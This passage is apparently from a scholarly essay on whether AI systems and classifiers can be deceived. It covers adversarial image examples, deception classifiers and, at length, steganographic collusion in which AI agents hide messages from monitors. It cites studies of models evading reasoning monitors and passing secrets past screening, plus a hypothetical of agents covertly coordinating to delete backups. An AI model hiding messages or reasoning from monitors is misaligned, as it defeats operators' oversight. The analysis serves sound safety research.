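His fourth mistake is relevant to tests in which researchers tell a model to get past its overseers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions. This finding is based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade them. Such an instruction makes it harder to attribute a deceptive aim to the model itself, but it doesn't affect whether the monitor can be deceived, since a spy who lies under orders still deceives people.

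Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used a language model to sort responses. This classifier reads the question, reasoning and answer, and compares them with the correct or expected answer. A response counts as deceptive if it enacts or materially helps "an attempt to mislead a recipient". Ordinary errors, open harm, and deceptive plans that the responding model considered but rejected don't count.

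That wording does not require the recipient to be a person. A false report to a keyword filter could therefore count even if the filter could not be deceived, because an attempt is enough. Openly disabling the filter would not count. A misleading habit that came from training would not count either, unless the response contained enough evidence of an attempt to mislead, so the rubric might miss a habit that gets harmful commands past a classifier every day.

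The sorting model is also a monitor. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators, but if a response misled both, the researchers would record it as honest. Asad and colleagues measured an effect only on people. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive responses, annotators said they would be more likely to follow the one that the model was more willing to defend.

*An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (2024) instead measured the effect on the target. The researchers had language models write over 10,000 misleading explanations for answers to multiple-choice questions and gave these to other models. They called those models "significantly deceived" because their accuracy fell. This measure requires no assumption about a program's beliefs, but a long irrelevant text that made a model answer at random would also lower its accuracy. To tell deception from distraction, one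 would have to check whether the model switched to the answer that the explanation defended, and whether an irrelevant text of the same length had the same effect.

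## Adversarial inputs

A misleading explanation and a page of irrelevant text can both lower a language model's accuracy, but only the explanation looks like deception. It is also unclear whether image classifiers can be deceived, since people can make them fail without telling them anything. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could alter every picture they tried so that it looked almost the same to people but a network misclassified it. One network labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich". Many pictures altered for one network also caused errors in others trained on different pictures.

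### How a tiny change flips a verdict

Suppose a classifier labels small greyscale pictures as "cat" or "not cat". Each picture has 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "cat" if the total is above 0. Every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5, and one picture of a dog has a total of −2.

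Now somebody changes every pixel by 0.01, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.005 to the score, but there are 1,000 of them:

$$-2+\varepsilon m n=-2+0.01\times0.5\times1{,}000=3$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the change to each pixel, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. The classifier now labels the picture "cat". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The more pixels a picture has, the smaller the change each one needs. With only 100 pixels, the same change per pixel would move the score by 0.5, and the label would stay the same.

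The direction of each change matters as much as the number of changes. If someone brightened or darkened each pixel by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.16. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar contrast in real classifiers. Random noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable to people still left 51% of them correctly classified, but much fainter changes designed for a particular classifier made it misclassify all of them.

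An adversarial input can make a classifier respond to a faint signal that lines up with its weights, even though the pictured object is far more prominent. Goodfellow and colleagues call this a sort of "accidental steganography". Their best-known altered picture still looks like a panda, but a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, as Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

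They also argued that large networks fail for the same reason as the toy classifier, because they behave too much like simple sums. This is more doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that networks depart from simple sums more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The toy example shows that a simple classifier can fail in this way, but it doesn't establish why complicated ones do.

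### Forgery, camouflage, illusion and glare

It is unclear what the altered picture of the dog conveys to the classifier, if anything. The person who altered it hasn't asserted anything, and anyone who looks at it will see a dog. If the picture is deceptive, it must be because of how it produces the wrong verdict. Comparing it with more familiar ways of producing errors can help to decide whether it is deceptive.

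A forged passport seems deceptive because it copies something that border officers have good reason to trust. The officer treats it exactly as she would a real one and forms the false belief that the forger chose. A moth that looks like bark makes no claim about itself, but it also resembles something that birds usually, and rightly, fly past.

An illusion doesn't have to be a copy of anything. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. Someone who has measured the lines still sees a difference but no longer believes in it. She was deceived only if she believed it, so a perceptual system can go wrong without anyone being deceived.

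Shining a lamp into a camera turns the picture white. The glare resembles nothing that the camera's software relies on, and it removes information without adding anything false. This seems to be interference rather than deception, although it could still mislead a person who took a white picture to mean that the street was empty.

An adversarial input resembles both the passport and the glare in some ways. Like a forger, the attacker can often choose the result, making the classifier label a picture of a dog as a cat rather than just as something other than a dog. But the altered picture looks nothing like a cat to people.

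That needn't settle the matter, because people may be looking for the wrong kind of resemblance. A guard dog might let in a stranger at night because he is wearing its owner's coat. Someone who couldn't smell the coat would think the dog had malfunctioned, but it responded to a scent that really is associated with its owner. The altered picture would be similar if it contained something that really is associated with cats.

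### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that altered pictures do contain something of this kind. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. If $y$ is 1 for cats and −1 for everything else, a feature is useful but "non-robust" when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\quad\text{but}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

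The first part means that the feature tends to go with the right category in ordinary pictures. The second means that after the worst small change $\delta$ to each picture, the feature tends to go with the wrong category. The toy classifier's score would be such a feature if cats usually scored about 2 and other things about −2, since a change of 5 could flip the sign of either score.

To find out whether real photographs contain useful features of this kind, they carried out an experiment in four steps:

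1. They trained an ordinary classifier on a standard set of photographs.
2. They picked a class for each photograph and altered the photograph slightly until the classifier put it in that class.
3. They gave the altered photograph the label of the new class, so that a photograph of a cat might now have the label "deer".
4. They trained a new classifier on nothing but these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

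In one version they picked the new class at random. In another they replaced each class with the next one on a list, so all the cats became "deer". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a set of larger photographs in nine classes taken from ImageNet. The table gives the share of normal photographs that the new classifiers classified correctly.

| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
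|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a classifier that learned from the visible shapes would have called every cat a deer and got nearly everything wrong. To recognise deer, the new classifier must have learned something that the alterations added to the photographs labelled "deer" and that photographs of real deer also contain.

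In a companion experiment, the researchers built training pictures that kept mainly the features used by a classifier trained to withstand alterations. An ordinary classifier trained on these pictures correctly classified 48.2% of slightly altered photographs, compared with 4.5% after normal training. But its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.3% to 85.4%, so some of the features that made classifiers vulnerable had also helped them classify unaltered photographs.

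Ilyas and colleagues conclude that classifiers use whatever predicts the label, and give a tail or a pair of ears no priority over a faint pattern that predicts it equally well. On this account, the altered picture of a dog contains conflicting evidence, a dog's shape and a pattern typical of cats, but people notice only the shape.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* records the objection that the new classifier may only have recovered the first classifier's way of sorting pictures. Ilyas and his co-authors replied that the experiment also worked when the two classifiers had different designs, so the second couldn't have just copied the first one's weights. They agreed that it had learned the same features, but argued that it could only have done so if the alterations changed features that are good for classification.

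### Mimicry and broken computations

Other alterations don't contain anything useful. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for alterations that would fool one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. These fooled the intended classifier 99.3% of the time, but only 1.7% of them also fooled a newly trained one, compared with 82.5% of alterations made in the standard way.

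He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A classifier trained on the standard alterations got 33.2% of normal photographs right, while one trained on his special alterations got 2.8%. The second classifier had learned to match visible shapes to the shifted labels, so it called cats "deer". Ilyas and his co-authors accepted the result and said they had never claimed that all adversarial inputs depend on useful features.

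An even simpler case involves pictures that are almost entirely black or almost entirely white. Nakkiran gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label and trained a network until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to reverse the network's classification of almost every new picture, although a simple classifier could have withstood changes of 0.9. The network had drawn the boundary between the two classes badly, since a black picture made 0.01 lighter contains no subtle sign of whiteness.

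These experiments support a distinction between two kinds of adversarial input. Some alterations add a pattern that usually does indicate a cat. "Cat" is then an appropriate response to that pattern, and the picture is a mimic, much like the predatory firefly's flash. Other alterations only exploit a badly drawn decision boundary, so the classifier isn't responding to a sign of anything and the case is closer to jamming.

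"Jamming" doesn't fit perfectly, because glare makes a camera's output unreliable, while Nakkiran could choose the wrong answer in advance. A bent wire that opens a lock may be a better comparison. It gets the result the burglar wants without resembling the owner's key, much as the operation on Ben's brain produced a belief without evidence.

The attacker's intentions don't distinguish the two kinds, since he wants a dog classified as a cat either way. He may not even know why his alteration works, whereas a forger who deceives people usually knows what he is copying. A single alteration can also be of both kinds. Finding out how much of it is mimicry requires testing whether it fools independently trained classifiers, or whether a new classifier can learn anything about normal pictures from it.

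Even in the clearest cases of mimicry, a classifier's label "cat" raises the same problem as a monitor's label "safe". The label is false only if it is a claim about what the picture shows, rather than about how the picture resembles the training pictures.

### Whether the patterns are real

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubted that the faint patterns are as useful as they seem. They trained networks on pictures containing mainly these patterns, using training with labels and three methods that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then measured how well each network's internal representations could be used to classify pictures, compared with those of a network trained by the same method on normal pictures.

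On CIFAR-10, the faint patterns gave as little as 31% of normal accuracy, while features from classifiers trained to withstand alterations gave at least 79%. Altered pictures made to fool a network trained by one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues therefore describe the faint patterns as shortcuts that work for a particular kind of training.

But a shortcut can still be a reliable sign. Suppose all the deer in a collection, and nothing else, were photographed with a camera that gives pictures a slight green tint. The tint would have nothing to do with what deer look like, but it would predict the label "deer" perfectly. Someone who added the tint to a photograph of a cat would then be faking a sign the classifier had learned to rely on.

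But the tint would indicate nothing outside that collection. Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers on photographs from the same collections as the training photographs, so their results show only that the patterns go with the categories in those collections. As with Skyrms's measure of misinformation, it can therefore matter whether one counts the training examples or the new ones.

A newer explanation puts more of the blame on how networks store what they learn. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions in which to keep them apart, which researchers call superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction $v$, and because there isn't room for all the directions to be at right angles, they overlap. When the network reads off how strongly feature $j$ is present, it gets

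$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

where $a_j$ is the feature's own strength and the sum is interference from all the others. The interference is small in ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, so that together they look like a strong signal for $j$, much as 1,000 tiny changes added up to 5 in the toy classifier.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they could control the overlap. When a network had room to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input. They then tested vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier than those in the earliest studies. An alteration that made one of these misclassify a truck as a car also strengthened the evidence for "ship" and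 weakened it for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. The predictions matched the results closely in networks with little room for the ten classes (a correlation of 0.89) but only weakly in those with a dimension for each class (0.16). They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial inputs but isn't the only cause.

If superposition is the main cause, adversarial inputs are less like mimicry than the relabelling experiment suggests. In that case, small changes in many features unrelated to cars, such as a trace of ship and a shortage of horse, happen to add up to the output "car", much as faint sounds from other calls on a telephone line can add up to a word. The classifier can't have learned to associate these combinations with cars, because ordinary pictures don't contain them.

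However, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think their account can explain the relabelling experiment too, because the overlapping signals come from useful features. They think superposition may well be the primary explanation for adversarial examples, but their evidence from a full-sized classifier is indirect. Networks trained to withstand alterations seemed to have less superposition, but Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition directly to test its effect.

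Elimadi (2026) tries to join the two explanations in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. He gave toy networks 100 features to represent, 70 of them very weak, and found that training against alterations made the networks drop exactly those 70. Because he had decided in advance that weak features would stand for non-robust ones, the result shows how the explanations could fit together more than it shows that they do.

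Adversarial inputs clearly still work on newer kinds of networks than those in which researchers first found them, and researchers still disagree about the cause. But Stevinson and colleagues trained small transformers to classify small images, so their results are poor evidence of how easily anyone can fool the largest current models.

### People who see what the classifier sees

Some of these alterations affect people too, so they can't all be treated as a peculiarity of machines. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that altered pictures that fooled many different computer models also influenced how people classified them when they had little time to look. One of these pictures, which Buckner reproduces, shows a cat that people often took for a dog.

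Most of us would say that the picture fooled those people. If the same alteration worked on the models for the same reason, it would be odd to deny that it fooled the models too. Someone who thinks deception requires belief can reply, as with the cashier and the vending machine, that only the person could look again and change her mind. The experiment doesn't refute that reply, but it suggests that the difference between people and models lies in what happens after the first impression.

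Buckner reports that Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that computers had confidently labelled, many of them meaningless patterns, and asked which label a computer was likely to have chosen. For most of the pictures, people guessed correctly more often than chance. Many of the patterns were plainly visible, so the result doesn't show that people can detect the faint ones in an altered photograph.

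Zhou and Firestone suggest that classifiers judge similarity much as people do, but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person can say that a pattern looks like an armadillo without believing that it is one, just as she can see two lines as unequal after measuring them and finding them equal. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can only answer "armadillo". This is a good reason to doubt that it has been deceived as a person might be, because being deceived by an appearance normally means accepting it when one could have doubted it.

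Buckner connects the faint patterns with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", yet we expect future emeralds to be green. Quine answered that evolution shaped us to notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive. Classifiers did not evolve this way, so they may rely on regularities that people would never consider, and some of these may predict future cases well.

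Buckner leaves open whether the patterns are real properties that only an "alien" kind of perception can detect, or artefacts of deep learning, like the flares a camera lens adds to a photograph. He thinks scientists need a theory of such artefacts before they can decide which patterns to trust. He goes too far in concluding that the patterns are never mere overfitting, because Nakkiran produced adversarial inputs from overfitting alone.

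Whether a pattern is an artefact may not matter much for deception. A lens flare isn't part of the scene, but it is good evidence that a bright light was near the edge of the picture. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate flares with sunshine, and it labels an indoor photograph "outdoors" because somebody painted a flare onto it. That person has faked a usually reliable sign, which he would not have done by pointing a lamp at the lens until the whole picture turned white.

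## Steganographic collusion

In steganographic collusion, AI systems hide messages to each other in texts that can get past a monitor. Unlike a flare painted onto an indoor photograph, which is a false sign, such a text can do this even if everything in it is true.

### Two prisoners and a warden

The problem is usually described with a scenario that Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, presented in 1983. Two accomplices are about to be locked in separate cells. The warden will let them exchange letters through his agents, but only if he can read everything in them, because he suspects that the two will plan an escape. The prisoners accept because they have no other way to communicate, so they have to hide their plan in letters that seem innocent.

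The warden plans to forge a letter from one prisoner to the other. This would be deception in the traditional sense, since the recipient would have a false belief about who wrote it. Simmons also describes the prisoners as deceiving the warden, but this is less obviously deception, because every sentence in their letters may be true.

Suppose two AI agents take the place of the prisoners and a monitor takes the place of the warden. One agent runs a company's customer database and the other runs its backups. The first sends the second a status report with a hidden message, "delete the backups tonight". The monitor reads the report and returns "allow". The second agent can read the hidden message, so nobody has deceived it. If the agents deceived anyone, it was the monitor or its operator.

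### What counts as hiding well

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition of successful hiding, which *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates. For every possible text $x$, let $P_C(x)$ be the probability that it occurs in ordinary correspondence, and $P_S(x)$ the probability that it occurs when the writers are hiding messages. The hiding is secure to within $\varepsilon$ if

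$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\,\ln\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}\le\varepsilon$$

The sum is the relative entropy between the two kinds of text. It is zero if they are statistically identical and grows as they diverge. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose the warden can go only by whether a letter mentions the weather. Half of ordinary letters do, and so do 60% of letters that hide a plan. The relative entropy is then

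$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx0.02\text{ nats}$$

If he stops every letter that mentions the weather, he catches 60% of the plans but also stops 50% of the ordinary letters, a difference of 10 percentage points. A general inequality, which El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2022) use in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia*, shows that no detector could do better at $\varepsilon=0.02$:

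$$\text{hit rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}\le\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}}=\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$$

A warden who is willing to stop only 1% of ordinary letters will catch at most 11% of the plans, however clever he is.

That limit applies to a single letter. Relative entropy adds up over independent letters, so the limit rises to 50 points after 25 letters, and after 100 letters it no longer protects the prisoners. If they write often, they have to hide less in each letter. For imperfect hiding in images, *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) gives the rule that the total amount hidden can grow only with the square root of the number of images, so four times as many images can safely carry only twice as much.

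Cachin's definition concerns what an observer could tell apart, not what anyone believes. The prisoners' letters could meet it even if the warden never read them, whereas deception requires an effect on somebody. And a warden who is certain that the prisoners are plotting isn't deceived by letters he can't distinguish from ordinary ones, even though he can't find the plan in them.

Perfect hiding, with $\varepsilon=0$, gives the warden no evidence, not even misleading evidence. Suppose 30% of the letters contain a plan. Any given text is as likely to appear in a letter with a plan as in one without, so after the warden reads a letter, the probability that it contains a plan is still 30%. By Skyrms's measure of information, the letter carries $\log_2(0.3/0.3)=0$ bits about whether it contains a plan. If the hiding is imperfect, reading a letter with a plan will, on average, slightly raise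 the probability that it contains one. The prisoners can't avoid this by making their letters look more innocent than ordinary ones, because excessive innocence would then be a sign of a plan.

So if hidden messages deceive, they do so by leaving out evidence that an open message would have supplied, not by adding false evidence as a forged letter does.

### Invisible ink and cover letters

Leaving out evidence isn't always deception. Suppose a prisoner sends a sheet of paper that looks blank but has a plan written on it in invisible ink. The warden may falsely conclude that the sheet is blank, but he may also wonder why anybody would post a blank sheet. If the prisoner instead hides the plan in a letter about his mother, the warden has an explanation for the letter and stops looking. The invisible ink mainly conceals the plan, while the letter about his mother disguises why he is writing.

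The difference is one of degree, because the warden can form a false belief in both cases. He may believe that the blank sheet has nothing on it, or that the letter contains only news about someone's mother. If he passes the sheet along without thinking about it, he is only ignorant of the plan, which on Mahon's view isn't enough for deception.

The philosopher Thomas Carson would also ask what the warden was entitled to expect. Carson holds that withholding information isn't normally deception. A shopkeeper doesn't deceive customers by not telling them what he paid for his stock. But withholding can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide the information, as when a tax adviser doesn't mention an exemption her client could claim.

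The prisoners accepted the warden's condition that their letters be open to him, so on Carson's view even the invisible ink could count as deception. It would be different if a burglar stole a letter written in the same ink and found nothing in it. The burglar would have no right to expect openness, and the writer would only be protecting her privacy.

An operator creates the same kind of expectation when she tells her agents to write nothing to each other that the monitor can't understand. An agent may never have agreed to this rule, but Carson's condition doesn't require a promise. It does require somebody who expects something. The operator has that expectation and a keyword filter doesn't, so on this view she is a better candidate for the target of the deception than her monitor is.

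### The same message sent openly

As with "routine cleanup", comparing the monitor's verdict on the hidden content with its verdict on the same content in plain words shows whether the hiding changed the verdict. Each of the main definitions requires this comparison, though for different reasons.

If deception requires a false belief, a language-model monitor that writes "this is only a routine report" may meet that requirement, because the report also contains a hidden plan. But suppose the monitor reads only the first paragraph of each report. It would have written the same sentence even if the agents had stated the plan openly in the fourth paragraph, so hiding the plan didn't cause the false belief.

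Ward and colleagues' acceptance test compares what the monitor does with what it would do if it detected that a proposition was false. The proposition could be "this report contains no hidden message" or "this report contains nothing harmful", and the result can depend on which is chosen. Suppose the hidden message is merely "good morning". A strict monitor might block any report in which it detected a hidden message, but allow "good morning" in plain words. If it allows the report, it falsely accepts that nothing is hidden, but this doesn't show that it accepts anything false about harm. If the hidden message is about the backups, the monitor may be wrong about both. Distinguishing the two errors requires sending the monitor the same content openly.

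The result about perfect hiding is a problem for Birch's response-based definition. The agents do exploit a trained classifier's learned response to harmless reports, but the definition also requires the signal to make the harmless situation more probable. A perfectly hidden message does not change that probability. It makes the situation look more probable only when compared with an open message. A defender of the definition can adopt that comparison, but then the agents' deception consists largely in not writing openly.

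### Measuring what each reader can use

Cachin's definition is hard to apply to language models because it requires knowing what ordinary text looks like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026) points out that this becomes circular for a model's written reasoning, since collecting ordinary reasoning requires already knowing which reasoning has something hidden in it. The paper reproduces some strangely worded reasoning by OpenAI's model o3, and it isn't clear whether the wording encodes anything or is just a habit.

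Their alternative is to look at what two readers can do with a message. The receiver may know how to decode it. The other reader is a "sentinel", a trusted model of comparable ability that doesn't know the code. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ is the improvement that the message makes to the receiver's best decisions, and $I_{\text{sen}}$ the improvement that it makes to the sentinel's, the "steganographic gap" is

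$$\Delta_{\text{steg}}=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}}$$

Suppose an auditor asks the receiver and the sentinel which of four files the first agent is trying to delete. Without the status report, each is right 25% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 95% of the time and the sentinel 30%. The report improves the receiver's accuracy by 70 points and the sentinel's by 5, so the gap is 65 points. A message is steganographic for that task and that sentinel if the gap is above zero.

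Like Cachin's definition, this one doesn't mention belief. It resembles the response-based definitions because it depends on what readers do. It can also detect hiding that is perfect in Cachin's sense, because the receiver's decisions reveal the message even if the text doesn't.

A message that seems to hide information doesn't count as steganography if an outside model can use it just as well as the intended reader. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, and the summaries came to convey the decision without stating it. An untrained model predicted the decision from these summaries as well as the trained model did, about 88% of the time. Because the trained model had no advantage, the summaries were in an open code, although a keyword filter would have missed it.

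The gap can also be positive when nobody has hidden anything. For example, two surgeons' notes to each other will help a third surgeon more than they help a lawyer. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish deliberate hiding from a difference in ability, and suggest repeating the test with more capable sentinels. If the gap persists, hiding becomes the more likely explanation. The measure will also miss a message that the receiver acts on only after the test ends.

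Even a large gap caused by deliberate hiding shows only that a reader like the sentinel misses something. It doesn't establish deception, because the monitor may not have been set up to check for the hidden content, or might have allowed the same content in plain words.

### How well models do it

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) describe *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* as the first study of secret collusion among leading language models. In about 26% of attempts, copies of GPT-4 coordinated through hidden messages without an overseer noticing. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from the models of that time, but that models' abilities were rising fast.

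In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) tested the harder task of working through a problem in hidden form while appearing to answer an unrelated question. The model was writing for itself rather than for an accomplice. An attempt counted as a success only if the model escaped detection by a monitor and solved a problem that it failed both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote meaningless filler. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, succeeded at most 11% of the time on any type of problem, and in most cases never. In a separate test of 34 models, some could hide a short series of numbers that Karpov had given them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hiding 54% of the shortest series without a mistake. The models in the first test seem to have failed because they had to work through the problem and hide their work at the same time.

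Passing a small secret to a partner is evidently easier. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a security incident in which one model knew which of four connections was malicious and was told to keep this confidential. This model wrote updates about a public report for a second model, which worked for another company and had to choose a connection to block. Both models scored if the second blocked the malicious connection. They had agreed on nothing beforehand, and a monitor screened every update for disclosures and codes.

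After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the monitor approved all their final updates. The results varied a great deal with the model that wrote the updates:

| Model writing the updates | Correct choices | Updates the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
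| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

A blocked update counts as a failure in the figures for correct choices, which is why Sonnet 5 did worse than guessing. Opus 5 communicated the secret in three of its ten games. Each model played only ten games, and the secret was one of four possibilities, so the experiment doesn't show that Sol could pass on a detailed plan.

It is hard to say where the hidden message is. When Dineen and colleagues gave Sol's updates to a copy of the receiver that had no history with the sender, it chose correctly only 26.2% of the time. That copy is close to an ideal sentinel, since it is the same model without the shared experience, and using it as one would give a steganographic gap of roughly 70 points. But if a capable reader can learn nothing from the text alone, a monitor that judges "this text doesn't reveal the secret" is right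 about the text and wrong only about what this particular partner will learn from it. So whether the monitor's "allow" was false depends on what the verdict was about, as it did for "safe".

The monitor's instructions support the second reading. The monitor was supposed to block disclosures, including coded ones, so it would presumably have blocked an update that named the connection openly. Compared with that open message, the sender's wording changed the result from "block" to "allow", although the sender told the monitor nothing untrue about the report.

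### Collusion that nobody planned

The prisoners collude deliberately, but Motwani and colleagues argue that a badly chosen objective can lead AI systems to collude secretly without any intent to deceive. Suppose two agents earn 10 points for doing their jobs and 5 more if they coordinate in a forbidden way, but lose 20 if the monitor flags them. Obeying the rules earns 10 points, coordinating openly earns −5, and coordinating secretly earns 15. Training on these scores will favour any way of writing that helps the agents coordinate without being flagged, even if neither agent has a representation of the monitor.

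"Collusion" normally suggests an agreement, but Motwani and colleagues use it for any coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. Researchers already speak of collusion when simple pricing programs learn to coordinate without an explicit channel. Collusion also doesn't have to be steganographic. Dineen and colleagues mention an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, working on separate tasks, turned shared infrastructure into an unauthorised message board. Those agents coordinated through a forbidden channel, whereas steganography hides messages in a permitted one.

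The rules of bridge suggest that the wider use is reasonable. Partners have to disclose to their opponents what their bids mean, including any understandings they developed by playing together but never discussed. A pair can therefore break the rule without agreeing on anything. Their opponents can fairly complain, but calling the pair conspirators would be unjust.

Whether such agents also deceive their monitor depends on the definition of deception. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, they do only if they would have written plainly had they been sure the monitor would allow their messages. An operator could test this in a simulation by telling them that nothing will be flagged. If they still hide messages, the intention that the definition requires is missing, and the hiding may be only a habit. On Artiga and Paternotte's first account, a habit is enough if training reinforced it because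 it kept the monitor uninformed. Their later account also requires the monitor to represent something false, such as that the report contains no hidden message.

Two agents might also develop a private shorthand in training, with no monitor present, because it was quicker. If an operator later puts a monitor between them, it will miss much of what they tell each other. At first this is neither collusion nor deception, because the shorthand didn't develop because of any effect on monitors and the agents broke no rule by developing it. If the operator then forbids the shorthand and the agents keep using it, they are colluding in Motwani and colleagues' sense, even though their messages haven't changed.
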